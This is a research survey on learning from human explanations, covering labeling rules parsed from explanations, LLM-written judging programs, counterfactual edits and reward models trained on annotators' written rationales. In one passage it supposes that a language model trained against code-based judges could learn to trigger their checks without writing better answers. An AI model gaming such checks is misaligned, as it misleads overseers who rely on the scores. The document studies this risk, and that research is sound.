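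If the teacher can make k errors, Bar Oz and colleagues show that a learner can always keep its mistakes to (k + 1)d + k, and that some problems require almost that many. Each error can therefore add about d mistakes. In ordinary online learning, with only labels, each error adds about one mistake once there are many errors. Explanations can greatly reduce the number of mistakes when they are reliable, but on some problems each error adds more mistakes than it would with labels alone. Sabato's result shows that an error doesn't always add the full d mistakes. In the group model, d is on the order of m², but each exception adds at most m mistakes.

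### Corrections that change a robot's features

All of these methods need predefined features. In robot learning, language models now help turn a person's words into changes to those features.

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". Nineteen numbers described the scene, including the positions of the arm, the laptop and a person. A language model read each instruction and marked the relevant numbers. During training, the researchers changed the unmarked numbers at random and penalized the reward model if its output changed. This resembles a gradient penalty, but it measures the effect of an actual change instead of a slope.

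They also tried deleting the unmarked numbers. With perfect marks, both deletion and the penalty beat a model that received the instruction without marks. With the language model's marks, the penalty still helped, but deletion did poorly, especially with many demonstrations. If an unmarked feature turns out to matter, demonstrations can outweigh the penalty on it, but they can't restore it after it has been deleted. The model without marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the penalty.

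When instructions were clear, the language model marked every relevant number, but 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and 47% of those it marked were irrelevant. To work out what the person wanted to avoid, Hwang and colleagues had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path. It recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time. The share of marked numbers that were irrelevant fell to 30%, but the share of relevant numbers missed rose from 9% to 12%.

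In a test on a real robot, using the language model's marks to choose movements reduced the shortfall from the best available movements by 45%, compared with using no marks. The researchers again assigned the preferences, so the test doesn't show whether people's spontaneous instructions mention everything they care about.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from a complaint about what the robot just did. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to all electronics, and remove a seemingly irrelevant feature about a bowl. The model also writes the code that calculates the new features, and demonstrations then determine the weights.

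An earlier program could only add features. Its original version, described in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), got its reasons from a language model that compared the robot's movement with a demonstration, not from a person. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best), adding features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

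Broadening a feature requires guessing how general the person's reason is, just as "it has the right date" could be about dates or about facts in general. The language model uses common sense to guess. For example, someone who worries about a laptop probably wants to protect a phone too. Removing the bowl is a riskier guess, because the person said nothing about it. The robot could check by asking whether the bowl still matters.

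## Turning written explanations into labeling rules

A program can use a written explanation to label examples that the annotator never saw. If an annotator says an email is from a would-be postdoc "because it has a CV attached", the program can look for attached CVs in thousands of other emails. A *semantic parser* first translates the explanation into a condition that the program can check.

### Learning to parse from labels

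In *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations*, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2017) had online workers write 1,030 emails of seven kinds, such as meeting requests and reminders. Workers also wrote 235 statements about how to recognize each kind. A parser turned each statement into a condition that is true or false of any email, and a classifier used these true-or-false values as features.

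Most statements have several possible translations. A parser could mistranslate a statement that certain emails usually include a CV as a check for attachments containing the word "usually". Training favored translations that helped predict the labels, without anyone marking which ones were right. A check for "usually" wouldn't be favored, because it doesn't separate one kind of email from another.

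With ten labeled examples, this method reached an average F-score of 59.8 out of 100, compared with 48.7 for the best classifier that used only the emails' text. Correct translations written by hand would have raised it to 64.1. The parser found the exact translation only 30% of the time, but some of its errors were harmless, such as searching the whole email for "postdoc" instead of just the body. About a quarter of the statements were impossible to translate, including "These emails are from weird addresses".

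The parser also ignored words like "usually" and "always". Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2018), in *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*, later turned such words into probabilities and trained classifiers without labeled examples.

### From one explanation to a labeled dataset

*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) used explanations to label new examples. In one task, annotators judged whether a sentence suggests that two people are married. One sentence says that Joan Ridsdale got a tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". The annotator's label is "yes", and the explanation is that "her husband" is within three words of the second name. The procedure then has five steps.

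1. The parser proposes rules. It uses about 200 templates, skips words it doesn't recognize, and keeps every reading it finds. The intended reading is a labeling function that votes "married" if "her husband" is within three words of the second name and otherwise abstains.
2. Filters remove bad rules. Each rule has to label its own sentence correctly. If an explanation says that "his wife" comes "right before" a name, this test eliminates the reading in which "right" means "to the right". The filters also remove rules that duplicate others or give every sentence the same label, and they keep only the most specific remaining rule from each explanation.
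3. The remaining rules vote on about 22,000 unlabeled examples.
4. A label model combines the votes into a probability that each example is a "yes".
5. A classifier trains on these probabilities. It can learn from words that nobody mentioned, so it can handle sentences on which every rule abstains. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, it learned to use the phrase "could produce a". Across three tasks, the classifier's average F-score was 46.6, compared with 42.3 for the label model alone.

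### Weighing the votes

Suppose that two rules make independent errors. One is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If the first rule votes "yes" and the second votes "no", either the first is right and the second wrong (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) or the reverse (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79. With more rules,

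log-odds of "yes" = Σ v × log(a / (1 − a)),

where a is a rule's accuracy and v is 1 for a "yes" vote, −1 for "no" and 0 for an abstention.

The label model has to estimate these accuracies without knowing the true labels, which it does from how often the rules agree. Let c = 2a − 1, so that c is 0 for a rule that guesses and 1 for a perfect rule. If errors are independent and equally likely for both labels, the average product of two rules' votes is c₁c₂. Three rules give three such averages, which are enough to find three accuracies. If the averages are 0.32 for rules 1 and 2, 0.48 for rules 1 and 3, and 0.24 for rules 2 and 3, then

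c₁² = 0.32 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so c₁ is 0.8 and the first rule's accuracy is 90%. (This assumes that the rules do better than chance.) Hancock and colleagues fit all the accuracies together, but they too rely on agreement.

Correlated rules make the label model overconfident. Suppose three annotators give nearly the same reason, and the three resulting rules are each 70% accurate and always vote alike. Their shared label is still right 70% of the time, but a model that treats the rules as independent gives it a probability of 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93. If a rule that is 90% accurate disagrees with them, the model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the label from the three matching rules, when it should assign 0.79 to the label from the 90% rule.

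The estimated accuracies are also wrong. With two copies of the 70% rule and one 90% rule, the copies always vote the same way, so the average product of their votes is 1. The formula then gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and the 90% rule an accuracy of 66%.

Filters can remove exact duplicates, but rules from different explanations may still make the same mistakes. If people explain their choices with shared everyday theories, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, collecting reasons from more annotators could make the label model more confident without making it more accurate. *CARE* (2026) addresses a similar problem among automated judges by modeling a shared influence on their scores separately from true quality.

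### How much annotation the explanations saved

It took about as long to collect 30 explanations as 60 labels. The table gives F-scores from Hancock and colleagues.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Proteins affected by kinases | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

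Ordinary training does better than learning from explanations once it has enough labels. On the protein task, it scored 57.6 with 1,000 labels. The explanation method also relied on more than the explanations. The researchers tuned both methods on between 773 and 2,796 additional labeled examples, and they showed annotators the kinds of phrases the parser could handle. For the disease task, the "explanations" were English translations of existing code.

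Parsing errors hurt the results surprisingly little. From 30 explanations about married couples, the parser produced 156 rules, of which only 10% were correct translations. The filters left 19 rules, 84% of them correct. The average F-score across the three tasks was 46.6. Translating every explanation perfectly by hand would have raised it only to 46.8, while removing the filters lowered it to 31.2.

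A rule can be a correct translation of an explanation and still label sentences badly. One explanation for why two people were married was that "husband" came right before the first name. That rule was right 13.6% of the time when applied to other sentences. In a sentence like "Her husband John thanked Mary Smith", John is probably married to someone else. A mistranslated rule that checked for "husband" before the second name was right 66.2% of the time.

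### Softer rules and explanations as features

People tend to explain an example in such detail that the resulting rule rarely applies to anything else. *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a restaurant review that is positive because "fair" directly precedes "price". A strict rule misses "reasonable price" and "a fair enough price". The paper's system, NExT, gives partial credit for similar words and for words slightly farther apart than the rule allows.

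On TACRED, a dataset about how people and organizations are related, NExT scored 45.6 with 170 explanations. Strict rules combined by a label model scored 30.8, close to the 30.4 of a classifier trained on the labels that annotators could have produced in the same time. A classifier trained only on labels needed about 2,500 to match NExT.

*ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) used explanations without parsing them. It paired each example with an explanation, such as "they went on a honeymoon", and fed the pair to a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier then used BERT's internal representation of the pair as features. With 40 explanations, the F-score for identifying married couples rose from 52.9 to 63.5. A semantic parser given the same explanations reached only 53.6 because it couldn't interpret most of their content.

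When Murty and colleagues replaced the explanations' words with random ones, the score was 56.4, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on what the explanations said. In *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, Cui and Chen (2023) found that the gain came mainly from keeping BERT fixed. When they trained BERT along with the classifier, real explanations helped less, and only on some datasets, and random words generally did about as well. They think the added text mostly gives the network more room to adjust.

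### Rules written by language models

Current language models can read a written reason as part of a prompt and apply it to each example directly, or they can turn it once into code that labels the examples. The code takes less compute to run but is usually less accurate.

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) compares GPT-5.5's own judgments of answers with scores from Python functions that GPT-5.5 wrote from general criteria, such as coherence. The table shows how often each method picked the better of two answers.

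| Data | Code | Code with text-analysis tools (better of two sets) | GPT-5.5 directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 53% | 52% | 64% |
| Arguments | 81% | 82% | 90% |
| Chatbot answers | 64% | 74% | 79% |

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) combined many such programs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 of them from ten criteria. Each program scored both answers and abstained if the scores were too close. The researchers used up to 500 labeled pairs per dataset to select 8 to 21 programs, then weighted their votes with a label model. Across five preference datasets, the programs were right 78% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4.1 judging directly. The gap was largest on a dataset that GPT-4 had labeled (81% against 97%) and smallest on one labeled by people (72% against 76%).

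Code did better in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three programs for each search topic to grade how relevant passages were. When both had the same 16 human labels per topic, the programs agreed with professional assessors more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on four collections of short passages. The programs roughly tied with Sonnet on a fifth and did worse on two collections of longer documents. The comparison used different models for writing the programs and for judging, and the researchers chose the 16 passages to cover every grade, which required knowing the grades in advance. Labeling the three passages that best matched the search terms made little difference.

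### When a rule is still worth having

Labeling with code saves money when there is a lot to label. Agichtein and colleagues' programs became cheaper than Sonnet 5.5 after about 200 to 350 documents per topic. Huang and colleagues spent about $7 on programs that labeled 20,000 pairs, which would have cost an estimated $364 to label with GPT-4. But labeling directly with a language model is now cheap too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), GPT-5.2 labeled about 26,000 TikTok comments for $28. At that rate, $7 buys about 6,500 labels, although pairs of chatbot answers are longer and would cost more to label.

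People can also inspect and edit code. When a coding agent removed bonuses for lists and headers from Huang and colleagues' programs, the share of verdicts that decorative formatting could change fell from 23% to 14%. The correction only partly worked, because the decorated answer's win rate rose from 49% to 53%. Swapping the order of the answers never changed the programs' verdicts, because they score each answer separately, but it changed at least 40% of the verdicts of every small language model tested.

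Code that misses something is harder to fix. Programs meant to find passages about "cold bridging" in buildings searched for phrases like "thermal bridge", so they missed a passage explaining that heat crosses a wall through anything that isn't insulation. Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of correcting programs from labeled errors, and none improved agreement on new passages. Readable rules may also be easy to exploit. Dhole and colleagues warn that a language model trained against such code could learn to trigger its checks without writing better answers.

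A compromise is to let programs decide the clear cases and send the rest to a language model. This helped weaker models in Huang and colleagues' tests. Accuracy rose from 75% with OLMo-2 7B alone to 80% when it judged only the third of pairs that the programs were least sure about. Gemma-3 12B alone was right 87% of the time, and every mixture was faster but less accurate.

### Why preferences resist rules

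The phrase "her husband" is often good evidence of a marriage, whatever else the sentence contains. A reason for a preference, such as "it's shorter", is usually only one of several considerations. But the rule "the shorter answer is better" still passes the filters, because it is true of the pair it came from.

Suppose brevity does add 1 point to the shorter answer's score, while the other differences between answers add or subtract a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. A rater who always picks the higher-scoring answer will then choose the shorter one only 63% of the time, so brevity makes a weak labeling rule even though it is a true reason for the rater's preferences.

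Combining many weak rules could still give accurate judgments if their errors were independent. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one randomly chosen program was right 62% of the time on average. With independent errors, a majority vote of 20 programs that accurate would be right about 86% of the time, but the 20 programs tested reached only 71%, and 50 did no better. Correlated errors are a likely explanation.

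Adding conditions can make a rule more accurate. "For yes-or-no questions, prefer the shorter answer" is safer than the same rule for all questions, but it covers fewer pairs. Agichtein and colleagues found that programs written for each topic agreed with assessors much more than a single program for all topics did. A preference dataset might also need separate rules for each kind of request.

This approach might also need separate rules for each rater, because a label model assumes that every pair has one correct label. If most raters like short answers and a few like long ones, the model treats the minority's reasons as errors. Huang and colleagues removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, so their results don't show how much this matters.

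Agreement between rules is also a poor measure of how much raters care about each quality. A rule about accuracy and a rule about brevity may often conflict even if raters value both. When preference labels are available, a developer could instead use each rule's output as a feature and fit its weight with the Bradley–Terry formula. Hancock and colleagues found that voting beat using the rules as features by 9.5 points on their factual tasks, partly because voting could use unlabeled examples. A project would therefore have to test whether features work better for preferences.

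## Training on minimally edited examples

An annotator can also explain a label without stating a rule, by editing the example until the label no longer fits. If changing a few words turns a positive review into a negative one, those words mattered, and the unchanged text is compatible with either label. Training on these edits has made classifiers rely less on spurious cues, but it has also made some fail to use good evidence that the editors happened not to change.

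### Reversing a review

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to rewrite 2,500 movie reviews so that the opposite label applied. Workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made praise sarcastic by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks. Each edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

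Two workers edited each review, and only about a quarter of the words that either of them changed were changed by both. An edit therefore shows one way to reverse a label, and there are usually others.

The table gives accuracy on original and edited test reviews for a support vector machine (SVM) that weights single words and for BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
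|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Trained on the original reviews alone, the SVM did no better than guessing on edited ones. It had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones, and editors leave such words in place. The combined data includes both a positive and a negative version of each horror film review, so "horror" no longer predicts the label.

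The same workers edited the training and test reviews, following the same instructions, so part of the gain may come from learning how these workers edit. BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time. Results on reviews from other websites are better evidence. BERT trained on the combined data scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0% and 85.3% for BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews.

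Kaushik and colleagues also edited examples for natural language inference, where a classifier predicts whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. A classifier given only the hypothesis was correct 69% of the time, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. Workers therefore edited the premises and kept each hypothesis fixed, so that it appeared with all three labels. After training on 8,300 original pairs, BERT was correct on 77.8% of original test pairs but only 44.6% of those with edited premises. Training on the same number of pairs, most of them edited, lowered accuracy on the original pairs to 73.5% but raised it to 64.6% on those with edited premises. Training on 500,000 original pairs gave only 54.3% on edited premises.

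### Editing test examples

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend edits for a different purpose, to find out what a trained model has failed to learn. A contrast set is a group of small variations on one test example, most of which change the correct label. In one example, the model must judge whether two similarly colored, similarly posed chow dogs are face to face in a picture. In the variations, it must judge the same about cats, three dogs, or dogs of different colors.

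A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets every item right. This standard is demanding, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of four items right will get all four right only 66% of the time. On contrast sets for ten datasets, performance was up to 25% lower than on the original tests.

Gardner and colleagues want a dataset's creators to write these variations, because the creators know which abilities it is supposed to test. The researchers also keep contrast sets out of training, since a model could learn shortcuts from the edits themselves. A contrast set can reveal gaps in a model's abilities but can't prove that there are none, because nobody can write every variation. About a week of one person's work was often enough for 1,000 test examples.

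### Why edits break a spurious correlation

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to measurement. Suppose the effort someone puts into an answer makes it both more accurate and longer, and that raters care only about accuracy:

accuracy = effort + chance, length = effort + chance, rating = accuracy + chance,

where effort and each chance term have variance 1. If a model measures accuracy perfectly, linear regression gives length no weight. If it measures accuracy with error, length becomes useful, because a long answer probably took effort and is therefore probably accurate. Putting numbers into their formulas gives:

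| Error variance, accuracy | Error variance, length | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Noise in the causal feature moves weight to the spurious one, and noise in the spurious feature moves some of it back. Editing has a stronger effect. If an editor sets each answer's accuracy without regard to effort, length no longer predicts accuracy, so its weight is zero however badly the model measures accuracy. With an error variance of 1, and accuracy varying as much as before, the weights would be 0.67 for accuracy and 0 for length.

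To see whether real edits pick out causal features, Kaushik and colleagues took the training reviews and replaced either the words that editors had changed or all the other words with random ones. The table shows how many points of accuracy each classifier gained or lost.

| Words replaced | SVM, movies | SVM, Yelp | BERT, movies | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that editors changed | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
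| All others | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

Losing the edited words hurt performance on Yelp the most, as the theory predicts. Losing the other words slightly helped the SVM on Yelp but hurt BERT, so the unedited words were not purely spurious. The pattern was also weaker for an SVM trained on Zaidan and colleagues' reviews. Its performance on Yelp fell by 16.9 points without the highlighted words and by 14.6 without the rest. Words picked by attention or gradients did not follow the predicted pattern.

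### When editors change too few things

The results on inference did not carry over to test data from other sources. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on the 8,300 pairs that included edits and, separately, on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On a dataset drawn from ten other sources of text, the model trained on the edited set did no better. When the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" was added to the end of each hypothesis, it did worse, even compared with a model trained on only the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had edited. An edited pair repeats most of its original, so the edited set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

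Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can do harm. Suppose the premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor reverses the label by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The word "two" then appears under both labels, just as "horror" did, so the classifier learns to ignore it. But "two" is evidence for the label, since changing it to "three" would also have reversed the label.

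Each hypothesis can be described by whether it has the right action, whether it has the right number and whether it shares most of its words with the premise. Each feature is 1 for yes and −1 for no. In the original data, implied hypotheses have all three features and contradictions have none. Training finds the smallest weights that give every implied hypothesis a score of at least 1 and every contradiction a score of at most −1. The test hypothesis has the right action but the wrong number and few shared words, so it is a contradiction and should score below zero.

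| Training data | Weights (action, number, shared words) | Constant | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 | −0.33 |
| Originals and edited actions | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Originals, edited actions and edited numbers | (1, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

Editing only the action removes the weight on shared words, as intended, but it also removes the weight on number, so the classifier misclassifies an example it would have gotten right without any edits. Joshi and He prove that this can happen in a more general linear model. In one version, where the spurious features are as informative as the real ones, partial edits are worse than none if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the real signal. With four equally informative real features, editing three would still be worse than editing none.

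They then sorted the edits in the inference data by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. A model trained on inserted words scored 79% on new insertions but 55% on edits involving negation, where a model trained on unedited data scored 69%. However, on yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on replaced words beat training on unedited data for every type of edit tested. Training on more types of edit, with the number of examples fixed, improved accuracy on inference examples from other sources.

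The edits also made words like "not" a stronger cue for contradiction. Hypotheses containing such words were already mostly contradictions, and in the edited data even more of them were. That probably explains the poor result on "and false is not true". With more than about 2,000 training examples, models trained on ordinary data overtook those trained on edited data when tested on outside sources, perhaps because new ordinary examples keep adding new kinds of evidence while editors repeat the same kinds of changes.

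### Edited answers for reward models

Reward models are known to respond to certain spurious cues, so edits can target those cues directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. To add jargon, for example, it turned a sentence saying that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can also change the style in unintended ways, so they had the model rewrite the exaggerated version back to normal and compared the two rewrites, leaving out the original.

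Four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of these pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also like.

To correct the models, the researchers took existing preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained on the result. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The effect differed by feature:

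| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The design of the pairs helps explain the two increases. The winner was already better and now also has less of the feature. If it is one unit more accurate and has one unit less jargon, the difference is (1, −1), and training on such pairs alone makes the weight on jargon negative instead of zero. That does little harm if people dislike the feature, as they do vagueness. But when only one answer in the models' training data used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, so a model that learns to penalize lists moves away from people's preferences. The models' preference for flattery was also weaker than people's to begin with. Training on ties between versions that differ only in the feature, as in *Selective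 Tie Learning*, would avoid this problem.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) also use ties, but without listing the spurious features in advance. In their method, CROME, a language model identifies which qualities matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

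A more accurate answer may also come out longer, so these pairs alone could still teach a preference for length. CROME therefore also shows the same two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair counts as a tie. For a score gap of d, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)],

which is lowest when d is zero. If the rewrite made an answer one unit more accurate and half a unit longer, its difference is (1, 0.5) for the original question and (0, 0.5) for the unrelated one, where accuracy no longer counts. The tie then removes the weight on length.

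With a 9-billion-parameter model that compares answers in pairs, CROME raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also uses comparisons unrelated to the question, reached 82.5%. Every version with ties beat training on the quality edits alone. The researchers also tried paraphrasing an answer and calling the two versions a tie, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the answer's quality. Pairing answers with unrelated questions avoids this risk because it requires no rewriting. CROME still helped when a weaker language model did the editing (85.2%), which Srivastava and colleagues take as a sign that the method matters more than the editor's knowledge. But the weaker editor was three times the size of the reward model, so it may have passed on some of its knowledge.

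### Testing an explanation with edits

He et al. check explanations of a reward model's choices in two ways, by adding the supposed reason to the lower-scoring answer and by removing it from the higher-scoring one. They also use the results to train RewardExplainer, the program that proposes the explanations. It proposes several reasons for each choice, and direct preference optimization trains it to favor reasons that passed both checks over reasons that didn't. For one reward model, this training raised the share of RewardExplainer's explanations that passed from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

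More than half of the explanations still failed, even though the test is lenient. A rise or fall of any size in the score counts, so if irrelevant edits were equally likely to raise or lower it, a false explanation would pass both checks a quarter of the time.

Even a successful edit can be hard to interpret. In one example, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed reason is that the better response answers directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But the weaker response had confusingly said that cattle have wings "or the ability to fly", so the edit made it clearer as well as more direct.

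An explanation can also be true of the reward model without being a good reason to prefer a response. In one example, the problem was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. One response worked through the steps and got 24, and the other just gave 4. Both are wrong, since v is −1. The reward model preferred the first, and the explanation that it did so because of the step-by-step format passed both checks.

He and colleagues used such findings to correct reward models by adding the suspicious features to rejected answers, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. One model's score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training it instead on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the explanations. The same was true of the other two reward models.

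### Choosing editors and checking their edits

If the aim is to learn what drove a rater's choice, the rater should judge the edited pair and say how strong the preference is, regardless of who wrote the edit. Reversing the label automatically is risky because the rater may still prefer the edited answer for another reason.

Language models are the obvious choice for producing edits in bulk, but in 2020 human edits were clearly better. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews when trained with human edits, 80.0% with the same number of unedited reviews, and at most 78.4% with edits from any of four automatic methods. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) got better results in some settings from looser machine rewrites than from human edits. Joshi and He suggest having models generate varied edits and people label them. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel point out in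 *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* that existing datasets already contain nearly identical examples with different labels, so some pairs may not need to be written.

The number of edit types needed varies by task, but a project can test whether it has enough. It can leave one type, such as changes to numbers, out of training and compare accuracy on that type with that of a model trained only on labels. If training on the edits lowers accuracy, the model is probably ignoring evidence that the editors didn't change. The project can then give editors a quota for each type. Keeping plenty of unedited examples in the training set also preserves evidence that nobody thought to edit.

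The first way to check that nothing else changed is to compare measurable features. If edited answers are on average 20 words longer than the originals, the model can learn length from the edits. A classifier trained to tell edited texts from originals can catch subtler differences, although some are unavoidable when the edit changes the meaning. For reward models, rewriting both versions cancels some of the side effects. Placebo edits, which reword an answer without changing the feature in question, provide another check. If the score or the rater's choice changes almost as often after a placebo as after the real edit, the result of the real edit is weak evidence about that feature.

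## Training language-model reward models on written rationales

People usually explain a preference between two chatbot answers in a sentence or two of ordinary prose, and public datasets now contain many thousands of these explanations. Researchers have trained language models to write similar explanations, added explanations to the loss used to teach preferences, and rewarded models for making the same points as an annotator. Training models to imitate the explanations has worked worse than training on preference labels alone. The other two approaches beat label-only training in the papers that introduced them, but another group found that two versions of the third approach only roughly matched it.

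### What the annotators wrote

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published what they believe was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people. Annotators saw a prompt and two answers. They rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better one, said how much better it was, and explained why. They could reject both answers as invalid but not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences. Making ten ratings before choosing is a lot like the checklist condition in Wilson and Schooler's course study, so the ratings may have influenced both the choices and the reasons.

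Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely or averaged out to no preference. This filtering raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88 (where 1 is perfect) and left 6,766 pairs for training. It probably also removed many pairs on which people wanted different things, which are the pairs where a reason could add the most to a label.

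Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 pairs in a similar way. Each annotator justified the choice in one or two sentences of 10 to 50 words. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science answers, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge non-English answers. They could search the web but not use language models. Under the guidelines, people judging code also had to check whether it had enough comments. An annotator who complains about missing comments may therefore be giving the true reason for the choice, but applying the company's standard instead of their own taste.

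Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tried to preserve disagreement in their Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. Each person chose the best of four answers at a time. A language model wrote most of the opening answers in sets meant to differ in values, because answers generated separately tended to express the same values. About 44% of the comparisons include an explanation. One annotator liked an answer for its "measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". Human auditors checked the explanations, but an auditor can't tell whether a sensible reason is the one that led to the choice.

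At least ten people judged each of the 2,582 prompts in this dataset, so researchers could use it to measure how often people pick the same answer for different reasons. The experiments described here that trained on human reasons used the HelpSteer datasets, which combine several people's judgments into one label.

### Imitating the reasons

The NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer2-Preference trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to read a prompt and two answers, write the annotator's justification, and end with a sentence naming the better answer. Other versions learned to give only the verdict, or to give each answer a score. Wang and colleagues tested them all on RewardBench:

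| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Math and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Scores, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scores, best version | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best version also learned from the helpfulness ratings and from how strong each preference was, so its lead is weak evidence about the effect of justifications. The fairest comparison is between the model that learned to write justifications and the verdict-only model, which had the same format. Learning to write justifications lowered the overall score by about two points. Most of that loss came from math and code, which are far from the general conversations in the training data. On hard chat questions,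 the category closest to the training data, the model that wrote justifications did about two points better.

This kind of training raises the probability of every word the annotator wrote. If a justification has 40 words and the verdict has one, most of the loss comes from predicting the justification's wording. The model then bases its verdict on the justification it has just written, so a bad justification can lead to a bad verdict. If the annotator confabulated, the model learns to write the confabulation. Training on up to three people's justifications per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, perhaps because the model saw several reasons for the same verdict.

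Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and the justifications had no fixed structure. More structure or more data might change the result.

### Adding the reason to the preference loss

Just and colleagues keep the usual preference loss and add a term for the reason. They start from the probability of seeing both the preference and the reason:

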